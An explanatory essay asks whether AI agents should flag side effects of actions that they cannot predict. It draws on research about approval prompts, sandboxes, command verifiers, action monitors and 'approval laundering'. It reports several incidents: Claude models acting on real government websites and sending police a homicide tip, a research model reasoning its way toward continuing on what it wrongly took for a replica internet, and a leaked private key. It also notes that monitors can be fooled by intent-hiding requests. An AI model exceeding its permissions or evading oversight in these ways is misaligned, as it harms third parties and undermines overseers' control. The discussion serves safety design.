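# Should AI agents say which side effects of a planned action they cannot predict?

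## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to do things such as run commands on a computer, browse the web, edit files or send messages, usually because a person has given it a task. Its actions often have side effects, which are changes beyond the result the person asked for. For example, installing a program also takes up disk space, adds entries to configuration files and sometimes starts a process that keeps running after the installer closes. An agent can predict some side effects but not others. Should it say which ones it cannot predict, before it acts, while someone can still stop it?

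Suppose a user asks an agent to install a program that converts documents to PDF. The agent searches the web and finds a page recommending a free converter. The download button uses a shortened link, which redirects to another web address, and the agent has not yet checked where it leads. The converter's source code is unpublished, so the agent cannot read it to learn what the program does. The agent can confidently predict that a file will be saved to the disk and that a program will run with the user's permissions. But it cannot tell from the information it has what the program will write or which computers it will contact.

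An effect forecast is the agent's statement, before acting, of what an action will and will not change. A flag, also made before acting, names an effect or a source of effects that the agent cannot predict. In the converter example, the agent would forecast that the command downloads one file and runs it. It would flag that it does not know where the link leads and cannot see what the installer writes or which servers the installer contacts.

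Forecasts can be much more formal than that. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) sorts tool calls into four classes: pure (the call only computes something), read, write, and destructive (the change cannot be undone). Each tool also has a "footprint", a pattern naming the resources it reads and writes, with a wildcard for any argument still unknown when the software analyses the call. The wildcard is close to a small flag, since it marks where the forecast is incomplete. But the scheme requires someone to declare each tool's effects in advance, and nobody has done that for an installer written by a stranger.

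### How a proposed action becomes a real one

A language model cannot install anything by itself. In the usual arrangement, described in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model writes a structured request with the name of a tool and its arguments, and other software runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. The model then reads the result and decides what to request next. Permission systems act after the model makes a request and before the software runs it.

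In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that gap contains a set of rules and sometimes a person. The rules deny a call, ask the user about it or allow it. The software checks them in that order and applies the first one that matches. Because the software enforces the rules, instructions to the model cannot change what they permit. When a call needs the user's approval, a prompt shows a short description, the command and a few options. Anthropic's sample prompt has the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, and variants of yes and no, but no list of what the command will change. In one mode, a second model, called a classifier, judges proposed actions instead of the person.

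In the converter example, the user would see something like "Download and run PDF converter" above a command containing the short link. All of it would be true, but the user would know no more than the agent about where the link leads, and might not notice that the agent doesn't know either. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies approvals of this sort, which give the exact command but omit effects of the workflow it starts.

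Rules that inspect the text of a command do not help much here. Anthropic warns that a rule meant to cover downloads from the code-hosting site GitHub will not match a shortened address that redirects there. A stricter policy would at least force a pause. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI runs its coding agent, Codex, under network rules that allow expected destinations and require approval for unfamiliar domains. The link might well trigger such a rule, but the person deciding whether to approve it would see the same unresolved address.

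### Four states of knowledge

Before the agent acts, each possible effect of the action is in one of four states. Saying that the agent "knows" something here means only that its training and the information in front of it support that statement.

| State | Example from the converter | What the agent can write |
|---|---|---|
| The agent expects the effect | A new file appears on the disk | A forecast that it will happen |
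| The agent expects it not to happen | The word processor stops working | A forecast that it will not |
| The agent knows it cannot tell | The program contacts outside servers | A flag |
| The agent never considered it | The installer changes which program opens e-mail attachments | Nothing about that effect |

If the agent is wrong in the first two rows, it has made a bad forecast, which somebody can check. The last row is worse because, if the e-mail setting changes and neither the forecast nor a flag covered it, that is a missed effect, and nothing the agent wrote would have warned the user.

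Economists and logicians have long distinguished the last two rows as uncertainty and unawareness. According to *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024), someone uncertain about an event can conceive of it without knowing whether it occurs, while someone unaware of it cannot conceive of it. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a man who contracts to have a home built and does not foresee that city regulations might forbid the driveway where he wants it. He does not know that they will forbid it, but it would be absurd to say he *knows* that he does not know.

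Their formal version is short enough to give. Let Ω be the set of all possible states of the world and an event E a subset of it. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that E has happened, U(E) the set in which the agent is unaware of E, and ¬ means "the states outside". They ask three things of unawareness:

1. U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)). An agent unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know.
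2. K(U(E)) = ∅. In no state does the agent know that it is unaware of E in particular.
3. U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). An agent unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it.

The second condition is the one that limits flags. An agent cannot know that it is unaware of E, because knowing this would bring E to mind, and the agent would then be aware of it. So an agent can name an effect in a flag only from the third row of the table. The philosopher Kit Fine reaches a related result in *Ignorance of ignorance* (2017), which argues that, under plausible assumptions, nobody can know of their own second-order ignorance, that is, of failing to know that they do not know something.

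The three conditions also clash with the ordinary way of modelling uncertainty, which assumes that the agent knows whatever is true in every state (K(Ω) = Ω). Applying condition 3, and then condition 1 to the event U(E), gives U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))). By condition 2, K(U(E)) is empty, so ¬K(U(E)) is the whole of Ω. Since K(Ω) = Ω, ¬K(Ω) is empty, and so is U(E), which means that the agent in such a model is never unaware of anything. In practice, an effect forecast that assigns a probability to each item on a fixed list has no place for an effect that nobody listed. A proper scoring rule, under which reporting one's true belief earns the best expected score, can therefore reward honesty only about the listed effects.

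Most research on uncertainty in language models covers only the third row. *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models* (2026) criticizes earlier work on confidence for this, since that work addresses gaps a model can represent and largely leaves out the ones it cannot.

Even an agent that starts in the third row can easily leave it. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) describes a test in which agents faced questions whose answers nobody could know in advance. Adding an authoritative-looking panel of indicators raised the rate at which 12 frontier models committed to an answer from 6.5% to 54.0%. In a further comparison, the rate was 24.5% with no panel and 36.8% with an entirely invented one. None of these questions concerned side effects, but a download page with a security badge and a tidy list of features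 looks a lot like such a panel. An agent that reads the page could plausibly move from "I cannot tell" to a confident forecast without learning anything about the program.

### Statements that resemble flags

People often know that there is *something* they are unaware of. Halpern and Rêgo (2006), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, give the example of a family doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist. The doctor knows that the oncologist is aware of useful things the doctor is not, but cannot say what they are. In their logic, A means "is aware of" and X means "knows explicitly". The formula X(∃x ¬A x), knowing that there is something one is unaware of, can be true while ∃x X(¬A x), knowing of a particular thing that one is unaware of it, is false.

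The first formula expresses a general disclaimer: "This action may have effects I have not thought of." An agent could truthfully attach that sentence to nearly everything it does. The disclaimer would be the same for the converter as for a command that lists the files in a folder, so it gives the user no reason to treat the two differently.

A flag can name a source of effects instead of each effect. "I cannot see what this installer writes" covers the e-mail setting, even though the agent never considered it. So the border between the third and fourth rows depends on how coarsely one describes effects, and a flag that names too broad a source ("the computer may change") is just a disclaimer again.

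The probability that a task will succeed is different from a statement of which side effects the agent cannot predict. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent emits uncertainty signals at every step, and each complete run is labelled a success or a failure. Signals like these can help an agent decide when to ask what the user meant. But a PDF converter that an agent installs might work perfectly and also copy every document to a server abroad. The run would still be labelled a success, with no record of the copying, and an agent that had estimated a 97% chance of success would seem accurate.

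A report of side effects can also come after the action. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system that shows a coding agent a summary of its file changes after each command and leaves the agent to undo the bad ones. In 102 tasks where a harmless-looking tool deleted or overwrote a protected file, the agent reverted something in 66. Of the other 36, 33 ended in harm. Some effects also can't be undone after they are reported, such as a program sending a password to another computer.

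Timing also matters, though less, because a model may detect a problem and the software around it may then weaken or drop the signal over many steps. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) makes this point about conflicts between pieces of information. An agent might register at its third step that the link is unresolved but lose that fact by the ninth, when it asks for permission, so the user would get no flag.

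### Where the concern comes from

People worried about unforeseen side effects before there were agents built on language models. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. It attributes them to agents planning with incomplete models of the world. Even if its goal is acceptable, a self-driving car that minimises travel time drives fast through puddles and soaks pedestrians, because its model doesn't mark splashing as bad. In Boston, self-driving cars instructed not to hit obstacles stopped for seagulls that would not move, because their models left out that edging forward would startle the birds.

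Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons why an agent lacks this knowledge beforehand. Side effects are hard to identify in advance. People use a system in a different setting from the one where its makers trained and tested it. And many side effects are bad only because a particular user minds them, which is difficult to learn or write down. They add that side effects are hardest to spot at design time when they do not stop the agent from finishing its task. The converter that works perfectly while copying documents is an example. Severity ranges from effects a user can ignore to failures that force a product to be withdrawn from use, and they suspect that many fall in the middle.

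They focus on *undesired* effects. Our definition of side effect is wider and includes any change beyond the requested result, because an agent that cannot predict an effect often cannot tell whether the user would mind it. A planner with a hand-built model of puddles and roads also cannot mention what the model omits, but a language model has been trained on text about malicious installers and can at least say "I don't know what this contacts". More of its ignorance ought therefore to fall in the third row, where the agent can flag it.

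### Three positions

One view is that an agent should flag every effect it knows it cannot predict, because otherwise a user who sees no flag cannot tell whether the agent found nothing uncertain or decided the uncertainty was not worth mentioning. No rule in wide use goes this far. The closest is in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, under which a person should always be able to refuse a tool call and applications should show confirmation prompts. But the agent does not have to state which effects it cannot predict. The drawback of flagging everything is over-flagging, where flags become so common that they no longer separate risky actions from ordinary ones. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) lists a related danger of frequent prompts, which is that users approve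 commands without fully understanding the consequences, through fatigue or lack of expertise.

A second view is that the agent should flag only what could change the decision. An early version is a 2018 method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, summarised by Saisubramanian and colleagues. The agent first looks for a plan that changes no feature of the world it is unsure about. If it finds one, it proceeds without asking. If not, it asks the human only about the few features whose answers would most reduce its possible regret. In the converter example, the agent would first look for a well-known program with published source code, and would raise the unfamiliar one only if nothing else would do. The agent can also reduce its uncertainty before asking. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) uses the term epistemic actions for steps that improve the evidence for a later choice.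 Finding out where the link leads, without downloading anything, is one that takes little effort. The weakness of this view is that the agent has to judge what matters to the user, which it may not know.

The third view is that safety should depend less on what the agent says and more on containment and outside checks. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts with network access off and works inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what it can access. Wu and colleagues go further and run each command in a sandbox first, record what it does, and have a separate model decide whether to keep the result or roll it back. They note that the same command can clear away temporary files in one project and delete the source code in another, depending on a file the command refers to. Their comparison of predicted and observed effects is the best evidence for this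 view. They paired each of 102 dangerous tasks with a harmless task that had the same request and command. When the approving model received *predicted* effects, harm fell to 3.9% of the dangerous tasks, but the model also blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. With *observed* effects, the figures were 7.8% and 1.0%.

Prediction was slightly better at preventing harm but far worse at letting ordinary work through. Wu and colleagues attribute the false blocks to the uncertainty that remains after a prediction. They did not test whether the approver would have been better informed if the agent had separated its firm forecasts from the effects it flagged as unpredictable, which would be the most useful comparison here.

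Containment also has limits. A trial run covers one execution, and a program can behave differently later, or detect the sandbox and wait. Trębacz and colleagues use a separate reviewing agent to handle requests to leave the sandbox. They report that it refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager action, but caution that it guarantees nothing, because a model that hides its intent may still produce a request that looks benign. For the converter, a trial run with the network off would show what the installer writes and which addresses it tries to reach the first time. The agent still could not predict what the installer would do a week later on the user's own machine with the network on, and it could flag that uncertainty.

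## Why an agent cannot foresee everything its action will do

The agent with the PDF converter does not know where the short link leads because it has not checked. Checking takes a single request, so flagging the link instead would be a bit lazy. The agent also does not know what the installer writes, but it has no source code to read, so a flag might be the best it can do. For each source of uncertainty, it therefore matters whether looking harder would settle the question.

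### Where the uncertainty comes from

The address behind a shortened link may redirect again before any file arrives. An agent can follow these redirects to the final address without running anything. However, the server may send the next visitor somewhere else, so an agent that checks the link and downloads five minutes later could get a different file. The agent can avoid this by downloading the file once, inspecting it and running that same copy.

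Closer inspection helps less when a program's source code is unpublished. The agent can read the documentation, but documentation leaves things out. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that writes text to a file, as its description says, but also sends the tool's name and the size of the text to a service that collects usage statistics. Someone working on a confidential project might well object to that. Anyone who can read the code will quickly spot the extra line. Without the code, an agent can run the program in a sandbox and watch, but that shows only what the program did on that run.

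Scripts that call other scripts are easier to predict. The command `npm test`, from Anthropic's sample approval prompt, runs whatever the project's configuration file lists under "test". Suppose that entry starts a second script, which empties a folder of old results where the user also keeps a spreadsheet. An agent that reads both files can predict the deletion. Reading the files first is usually enough, except when a script downloads the next one while running or builds a command from values that don't exist until then.

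Remote services can change without notice. For example, an online calendar that let an agent move a meeting last week without notifying anyone might now e-mail everyone invited. The agent can learn this from the release notes if the operator announced the change. Otherwise, the agent has no way to see it, because the code runs on someone else's computer. Adam and colleagues mention a technical remedy called remote attestation, in which hardware certifies which program a server is running. But the operator has to set that up, so the agent cannot get it by checking more carefully.

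Hidden state means facts about the machine that affect the outcome but are not visible in the command, such as what a file contains. In another example from Adam and colleagues, a user asks an agent to copy a configuration file into a project and later to publish the project on GitHub. If the file contains a private key, publishing leaks it, although neither request looks dangerous by itself. The agent could discover the key by opening the file, but knowing about the key does not always prevent the leak. Adam and colleagues saw Claude 4.5 Haiku leak a key in a test where they had made the agent aware of what the file contained.

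State can also change after an agent checks it and before the agent acts. Suppose an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52, but another program then inserts a line near the top. The edit overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 640 edits to 224 Python files. After a shift of one line, edits addressed by line number corrupted 99.1% of the files without any error message. Edits that quoted the text they were replacing never silently corrupted a file, as long as the software required a single exact match, because an edit that finds no match fails. So an agent that cannot rule out a change in hidden state can sometimes choose an action whose effects depend less on that state.

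An agent cannot learn how people will react to its action by inspecting the computer. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted in unintended ways on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The company says the real-world impact was minimal. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. An agent can predict that such a message will arrive, but an officer decides whether to spend a day on it. The agent could ask people beforehand how they would respond, but they may react to the question itself. Often it can only say who will hear about the action and that it doesn't know what they will do.

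Finally, an agent may not know whether it is working on a real system or a test copy. Developers often keep a copy of a database in which deleting customer records harms nobody. The agent can usually find out which one it is connected to by checking the database's address or asking the user. But a good copy is made to resemble the original, and an agent can misread the evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models acted against real outside systems during security exercises. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. One internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet, although most of the evidence it had gathered suggested that the internet was real. It later realised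 its mistake and stopped.

That model looked hard and still got the answer wrong. Anthropic attributes this to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. It also showed separate instances of another model, Claude Mythos 5, the results of single steps without the earlier context. These instances were much more likely to interpret the results as signs of a real system. Having an instance that isn't doing the task check the evidence may therefore be more useful than having the original instance check for longer. An agent that remains unsure can write its forecast as though the system were real and say that it doesn't know whether it is.

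### What undecidability rules out

Some researchers make the more sweeping argument that predicting what a program will do is mathematically impossible. They base this on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run forever.

The proof starts by assuming that some program H always gives the right answer. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H's answer is that D stops, and it stops if H's answer is that D runs forever. H is wrong either way, so no program can always give the right answer.

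Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to nearly every question about what programs compute. If the answer to such a question is yes for some programs and no for others, no method can answer it correctly for every program. Whether a program ever deletes a file is undecidable for much the same reason. Questions about how a program is written, such as whether it has more than a hundred lines, are still easy to answer.

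In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) apply this to AI agents. They imagine an agent instructed to simulate some program M and, if and only if M stops, to delete the computer's root directory, which contains everything else. A checker that could always tell safe agents from unsafe ones would then reveal whether M stops. Because M can be any program, such a checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. They conclude that undecidability "renders risk pre-quantification impossible", meaning that nobody can measure the risk in advance.

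The proof is valid, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The checker in the proof has to handle every possible agent, always answer "safe" or "unsafe", and never make a mistake. The proof doesn't apply to a checker that may also answer "unknown". A checker that always answered "unknown" would never be wrong, but it would be useless. Practical checkers fall between that one and the impossible one in the proof. For example, we can tell that a script containing only the standard command `date`, which prints the date, deletes nothing, without solving the halting problem. The proof also doesn't apply to probability estimates. Someone can give an installer a 2% chance of deleting a user's files, and can test such estimates by checking whether about 2% of many similar installers do.

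The agent in the proof is easy to flag. A reader can see the instruction to delete everything, though they may be unable to work out whether the agent will ever reach it. The warning "This may delete everything on the computer, and I cannot tell whether it will" is true, and specific enough for a user to refuse.

Shi and colleagues themselves propose a system that depends on someone or something estimating an action's risk before it runs. The system calculates a safety margin, T/R, where T measures trust in the agent's current beliefs and intentions and R measures how destructive the action could be. It runs the action if the ratio is high, leaves the decision to a person if it is middling, and blocks the action if it is low.

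The theorems also assume unlimited time and memory. It may be undecidable in general whether an installer will ever contact a server, but it is decidable whether it will do so in its first minute on this machine in its present state. Running it for a minute on an exact copy of the machine would show this, provided that nothing outside the copy behaved differently. An exact copy is hard to get, though, because of hidden state and remote services. Most of the uncertainty in the converter example has nothing to do with Turing's or Rice's theorems either, since the agent would not know where an unfollowed link leads even if the halting problem were solvable.

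Undecidability implies that there is no best checker. Any checker that never makes a mistake must answer "unknown" for infinitely many programs. If there were only finitely many, someone could add the right answers to the checker and make it perfect, which undecidability rules out. But someone can always add the right answer for one more program, so every such checker can be improved. "Unknown" therefore describes the method used and the effort put into it, and a different method might settle the question. It is more accurate for an agent to write "I could not tell from the documentation" than "nobody can tell".

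### What a check before execution can settle

Software can check some properties of a command very reliably without running it. Althoubi built a verifier that checks whether a command follows the rules of the shell (the program that interprets typed commands), whether the program it names exists on the machine, and whether that program accepts the options in the command. The verifier collects each program's options from its help text and manual.

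Althoubi tested the verifier on 9,930 commands for 482 tools. Of these, 1,986 were valid and the rest contained one of four kinds of deliberate error. The verifier caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The first two checks alone caught half of the errors with no false alarms, because they use the shell's own parser and look up the program directly. All 198 false alarms came from the options check, each because the verifier had failed to extract a real option from the help text.

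The verifier could not extract any options for about 9% of the tools. In those cases it abstains, letting the command through without confirming its options. That is sensible for a filter that should not get in the way, but a user who sees no message cannot tell an abstention from a pass. Althoubi suggests that a deployed version could show a warning that does not block the command, which would come close to a flag. Abstaining on one more ambiguous kind of option cut false alarms to 7.0% and missed no additional errors. However, none of the planted errors was of that kind, so the test could not have shown any such misses.

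The errors were synthetic, and real mistakes by models may be distributed differently. Althoubi tested only 42 commands written by a Claude model, and all of them were valid. The bigger limit for effect forecasts is that the verifier can establish that a program exists and that the command is well formed, but not what the program will do. A command to download a file and run it would pass all three checks if the agent typed it correctly.

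*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that goes further and estimates whether a command is dangerous. The system converts the command to a standard form, then scores its structure, the kind of operation, the files it touches and its resemblance to known risky patterns. Reading a system file, for instance, scores lower than writing to it. Commands with a low weighted total pass, those with a high total fail, and a language model judges those in between unless the evidence of danger is already strong.

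On 549 test commands, 220 of them dangerous, CARE caught 75.9% of the dangerous ones and blocked 0.9% of the safe ones. It passed only 23 commands to the language model. When the same model judged every command without the rules, it caught 67.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 11.3% of the safe ones. Fixed rules were more accurate than the model's judgement here, and much faster. Information about *where* a command acts was especially valuable. Without it, the rules caught 52.7% of the dangerous commands instead of 75.9%.

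Still, 53 of the 220 dangerous commands got through. CARE examines one command at a time. It has access to the command's text and some information about file locations, but not to the contents of a script that the command starts, so a command to run `install.sh` looks the same whatever the script contains. When the language model is unsure, it has to block the command, but a bare refusal does not tell the user whether the system found a danger or lacked information. CARE does keep a record of its evidence, which someone could use to write a more useful explanation.

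Adam and colleagues find out what a program can do by using static analysis, in which software examines code without running it and considers every way it might execute. For the file-writing tool, the analysis produces a short summary that reveals the undocumented statistics: the tool may write to a file, and the text it receives may affect what it sends over the network.

But the path in each request determines which file the tool will write to, so an analysis of the code alone has to allow for a write to any file, including those that control the user's account. Adam and colleagues compared several forms of protection in three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. Static analysis alone blocked all three harmful versions but also one of the harmless ones. Adding small sandboxes inside the tool to check the actual path at the moment of writing produced the right result in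 all six cases. The demonstration covered only one tool server, written in Rust, and six cases are too few to give a reliable error rate.

An agent could use such a summary even without the sandboxes, because it chooses the file path. It could predict that the tool will write to that file, and flag that the tool will also send data over the network whose contents the agent cannot determine. However, the analysis needs the tool's source code and does not cover the shell commands, databases or web services that the tool calls. Adam and colleagues expect it to give more false warnings for Python and JavaScript, the languages many of these tools use.

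### How well models imagine outcomes

An agent can also try to simulate what an action will do. Some agents already do this to choose between actions. The model writes what it expects to observe after each candidate action, then picks the action with the best simulated result. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested how much these simulations help in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent finds, cleans, heats and moves household objects.

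Chen and Chen collected 1,590 decisions from 267 games, each with four candidate actions. One of the four was impossible, such as taking an object from a shelf the agent had already left. To find the best action, they used a planning program that had the location of every object. Three open models then rated each candidate from 1 to 9. Chen and Chen varied only the note attached to each candidate. One condition had no note, another used the model's own simulation, and a third used what the game would really show next.

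| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action chosen, no note | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Best action chosen, own simulation | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Best action chosen, true observation | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| Impossible actions imagined as working | 86% | 25% | 27% |

All three models benefited from true observations but not from their own simulations. Accuracy fell by about 11 points when Chen and Chen swapped the true observations between candidates, so the models were using the notes, but the simulations added no new information. In one case, Llama was standing at a garbage can where it had already seen the CD it needed. It imagined arriving at that same garbage can and finding the CD, so it rated this move above picking the CD up, although the game's actual response to the move was "Nothing happens."

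Prompting the models to check first whether an action was possible reduced these errors to 32%, 11% and 3%, but Llama then wrongly classified a quarter of the possible actions as impossible. A prompt that makes an agent more doubtful can therefore produce false flags as well as correct ones.

The gap was widest when the best move was to visit or open something the agent had not yet seen inside. In those cases, true observations raised accuracy by 18 to 21 points, while simulations changed it by between −3.0 and +2.1 points. A closed cupboard is similar to an installer without source code. The model can predict what cupboards usually contain, but it can't learn more about what is inside this one by imagining it in more detail.

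The simulations did help Qwen over whole games, raising its success rate on 134 new games from 81.3% to 90.3%, about as high as with true observations (88.8%). Yet when Qwen followed a simulation that placed the object it was looking for somewhere new, the object was there only 32% of the time. A note that repeated what Qwen had seen earlier, without predicting anything, raised success to 87.3%. Chen and Chen conclude that the simulations worked mostly as reminders. Qwen won more games with simulations that were mostly wrong, so an agent's success at its tasks is poor evidence that it forecasts effects accurately.

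The study tested fairly small models, only one step ahead, in a game with fixed rules. The strongest agents of late 2026 know far more about ordinary software. Reading the project files that a command depends on, or training on the outcomes of earlier actions, might also improve their forecasts. But the study gives some reason to think that knowledge matters more than the act of imagining. When Llama received simulations written by Qwen, its accuracy rose by 5.0 points, while Llama's simulations made both larger models worse. A second model's forecast for the PDF converter would help if that model knew something about the program, for example from complaints it read during training, but if neither model does, both forecasts are guesses.

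## What a flag must say for an approval to cover the action

An agent may check an action as far as it reasonably can and still be unable to predict some of its effects. Whoever approves the action will learn this only if it is in the approval record. That record is the information a person or an automatic policy saw when deciding whether to let the action run. For coding agents, it is often little more than the command itself.

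Zhang and colleagues measured how much such records leave out. In one of their examples, Claude Code requested permission to install the packages needed by Vite, a tool for building websites. The prompt showed the exact command, but the installation also started a script that the project had set to run at the end, and files in the project's folder changed. The record was accurate but contained nothing about files. Zhang and colleagues call this approval laundering, though it requires no bad intent, and in this case the installer was working normally.

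### Six classes of effect

To compare records with what commands really do, Zhang and colleagues sort effects into six classes.

| Class | What counts |
|---|---|
| Process | The command starts a program |
| File | The command creates, changes or deletes a file |
| Environment | The command changes settings that later commands inherit |
| Network | The command makes a network connection |
| Container | The command builds or uses a container, a closed-off environment for running software |
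| MCP | The agent gains access to a tool, or successfully calls one, through the Model Context Protocol |

Let R be the set of classes in the record, and let E(τ) be the set of classes that occur in a particular run τ of the command. The approval covers the command if

E(τ) ⊆ R for every run τ that the command could produce from the machine's present state.

Every class of effect that could occur must be in the record. In the Vite example, R was {process} and E(τ) was {process, file}, so the condition failed. One run with an omission shows that an approval does not cover a command, but a run without omissions doesn't show that it does, because the same command might behave differently the next time.

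Extra entries never break this condition, so a record that listed all six classes for every command would always satisfy it. Such a record would be useless because it would make every command look equally risky. Zhang and colleagues therefore report both recall, the share of actual effects that the record listed, and precision, the share of listed effects that occurred.

The classes are also coarse. A new PDF in the Downloads folder and a changed password file both count as "file", though most users would want to treat them differently. *Beyond Approved Actions*, by a different group (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes effects much more finely. In its main example, an agent marks an invoice as paid, and the approval permits only one change, which is that the status of invoice 4711 goes from pending to paid. The paper's software, EffectMatch, makes the change provisionally, compares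 everything that changed in the database with the approved list, and makes the change permanent only if they match. If a database rule has also added a notification, EffectMatch cancels both changes. In tests on 12 business tasks, it accepted every run without a planted fault and rejected the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and fault.

EffectMatch returns a third result, "indeterminate", when it cannot establish that it observed every relevant change. It then stops the work that depends on the result instead of assuming success. However, somebody has to list the permitted changes in advance. A company can do that for its own invoices, but nobody can do it for the PDF converter, because its code is unpublished. For the converter, a coarse statement that includes the unknowns is more realistic.

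### How much the records leave out

Zhang and colleagues matched 111 approval records with evidence of what the commands did. They then counted, three times, the records that omitted at least one class of effect. The first count used only the record itself. The second added general knowledge about the command, such as the fact that installing packages writes files. The third also added the project's own configuration files and scripts, which anyone could have read before approving.

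| Where the commands ran | Runs | Omissions: record only | With knowledge of the command | With the project's files too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test projects | 60 | 30 | 15 | 13 |
| Shared test projects, run in several coding agents | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Public software projects | 11 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 111 | 40 | 17 | 13 |

Knowing what the command generally does was enough to fix 23 of the 40 incomplete records. In the public projects, the two that remained were both for calls to a documentation tool. The records named the tool, but a 123-byte configuration file, which an agent could have read in a moment, showed that the tool was on a remote server, so calling it also used the network. The zero in the last column is encouraging, though it is based on only 11 runs. The 13 records that were still incomplete all came from test projects the researchers had built.

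These counts show that records omit effects, but not that somebody approved a command and got something else in any of the 40 cases. To establish that, Zhang and colleagues required evidence that someone had permitted that exact command, that the approval applied to the same files and machine state, and that the effects came from that run. Eight of the 40 cases had evidence of permission, but none met all three requirements.

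The third column also benefits from hindsight, because the researchers added the project's files after the runs. To test whether the files could improve a record beforehand, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that reads them and predicts which classes will occur. They finalized the program and its predictions before running 18 workflows, each from a different project that they had not used to develop it. One failed during setup. On the other 17, reading the files raised recall from 0.770 with the command alone to 0.926, while precision stayed at 0.941. Omitted effects fell from 10 to 3, and the remaining 3 were all file effects.

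In a test inside Claude Code's permission system, preparing a record took a median of 81 milliseconds, including start-up. The results are promising, but an earlier version of the program had a recall of only 0.694 on 12 other workflows, and Zhang and colleagues used its mistakes to improve it. The final test did not measure changes to the environment.

Even with better predictions, Zhang and colleagues still had to decide when to interrupt the user. The policy they chose in advance requested another approval whenever the files showed that the command would trigger something else, such as a script, or the program predicted an added effect or issued a warning. It requested approval in 17 of the 18 cases, including nine where the workflow ran with no effects beyond those the command alone suggested. They then tried a stricter rule on the same data, which requested approval only for predicted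 added effects and warnings. This cut the requests to 7 of 18, but the rule missed two of the seven cases in which the command-only record had omitted something. These figures give only a rough idea of the trade-off, because there were few cases and the stricter rule was chosen after the results were in. But asking about nearly everything is hard to sustain, because people get tired of prompts.

### One command, two builds

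Zhang and colleagues also built two small projects in which the same command does different things. In both, the user approves `npm run build`, and identical configuration files tell npm to run a script called `build.js`. Both scripts write a file, but the second then contacts a network address. The researchers' policy allows programs to start and files to change but forbids network access, so the right decisions are to allow the first build and block the second.

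| What the policy uses | First project | Second project |
|---|---|---|
| The command only | Allow | Allow |
| The fact that the command starts a script | Ask | Ask |
| Effects predicted from the project's files | Allow | Block |

Only the last policy can treat the two builds differently. No policy can guarantee the right decision on both builds if the information available to it beforehand, including the command, the description and any listed effects, is the same for each. Even if such a policy decides at random, it has to allow both builds with the same probability, p. It is then right about the first build with probability p, and right about the second with probability at most 1 − p. These two probabilities add up to at most 1, so they can't both be 1.

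The error probabilities are 1 − p and at least p, so they add up to at least 1. Making the policy stricter only moves errors from one build to the other. Using a more capable model doesn't help either, unless it has access to information that differs between the builds.

Wu and colleagues used pairs of dangerous and harmless tasks with the same structure. One system they tested, TS-Guard, judges a proposed action from the request and the conversation so far. It blocked the harmful command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and the corresponding harmless command in 8.8% of the harmless ones.

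If the agent can read `build.js`, it can predict the network connection and doesn't need a flag. But if the script downloads its second half while running, the agent can't read all of it and can write only "I can't tell whether this build contacts the network." That sentence would be equally true of both builds, so the policy would still treat them the same.

A flag can separate a build that the agent has read from one that it hasn't. Suppose a user wants the agent to go ahead with builds that it has read and found to be local, and to run all others with the network off. If the record lists only the effects that the agent expects, it will contain "process" and "file" both when the agent looked and found nothing else and when it couldn't look. The record is the same but the right decisions differ, so the lemma applies again (the proof never uses the reason *why* they differ), and no policy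 can reliably follow the user's rule from such a record. Adding a flag for the unread script makes it possible to follow the rule.

This is the strongest argument for flags, because it holds however accurate the agent's forecasts are. Zhang and colleagues list the remaining options when nothing available beforehand can distinguish two cases: put every effect that either could have in the record, ask again, refuse, or contain the action. These are sensible responses to a script the agent hasn't read. But they take time or make the agent less useful, and nobody would choose them for a script the agent had read and found harmless, so the approver has to know whether the agent has read it.

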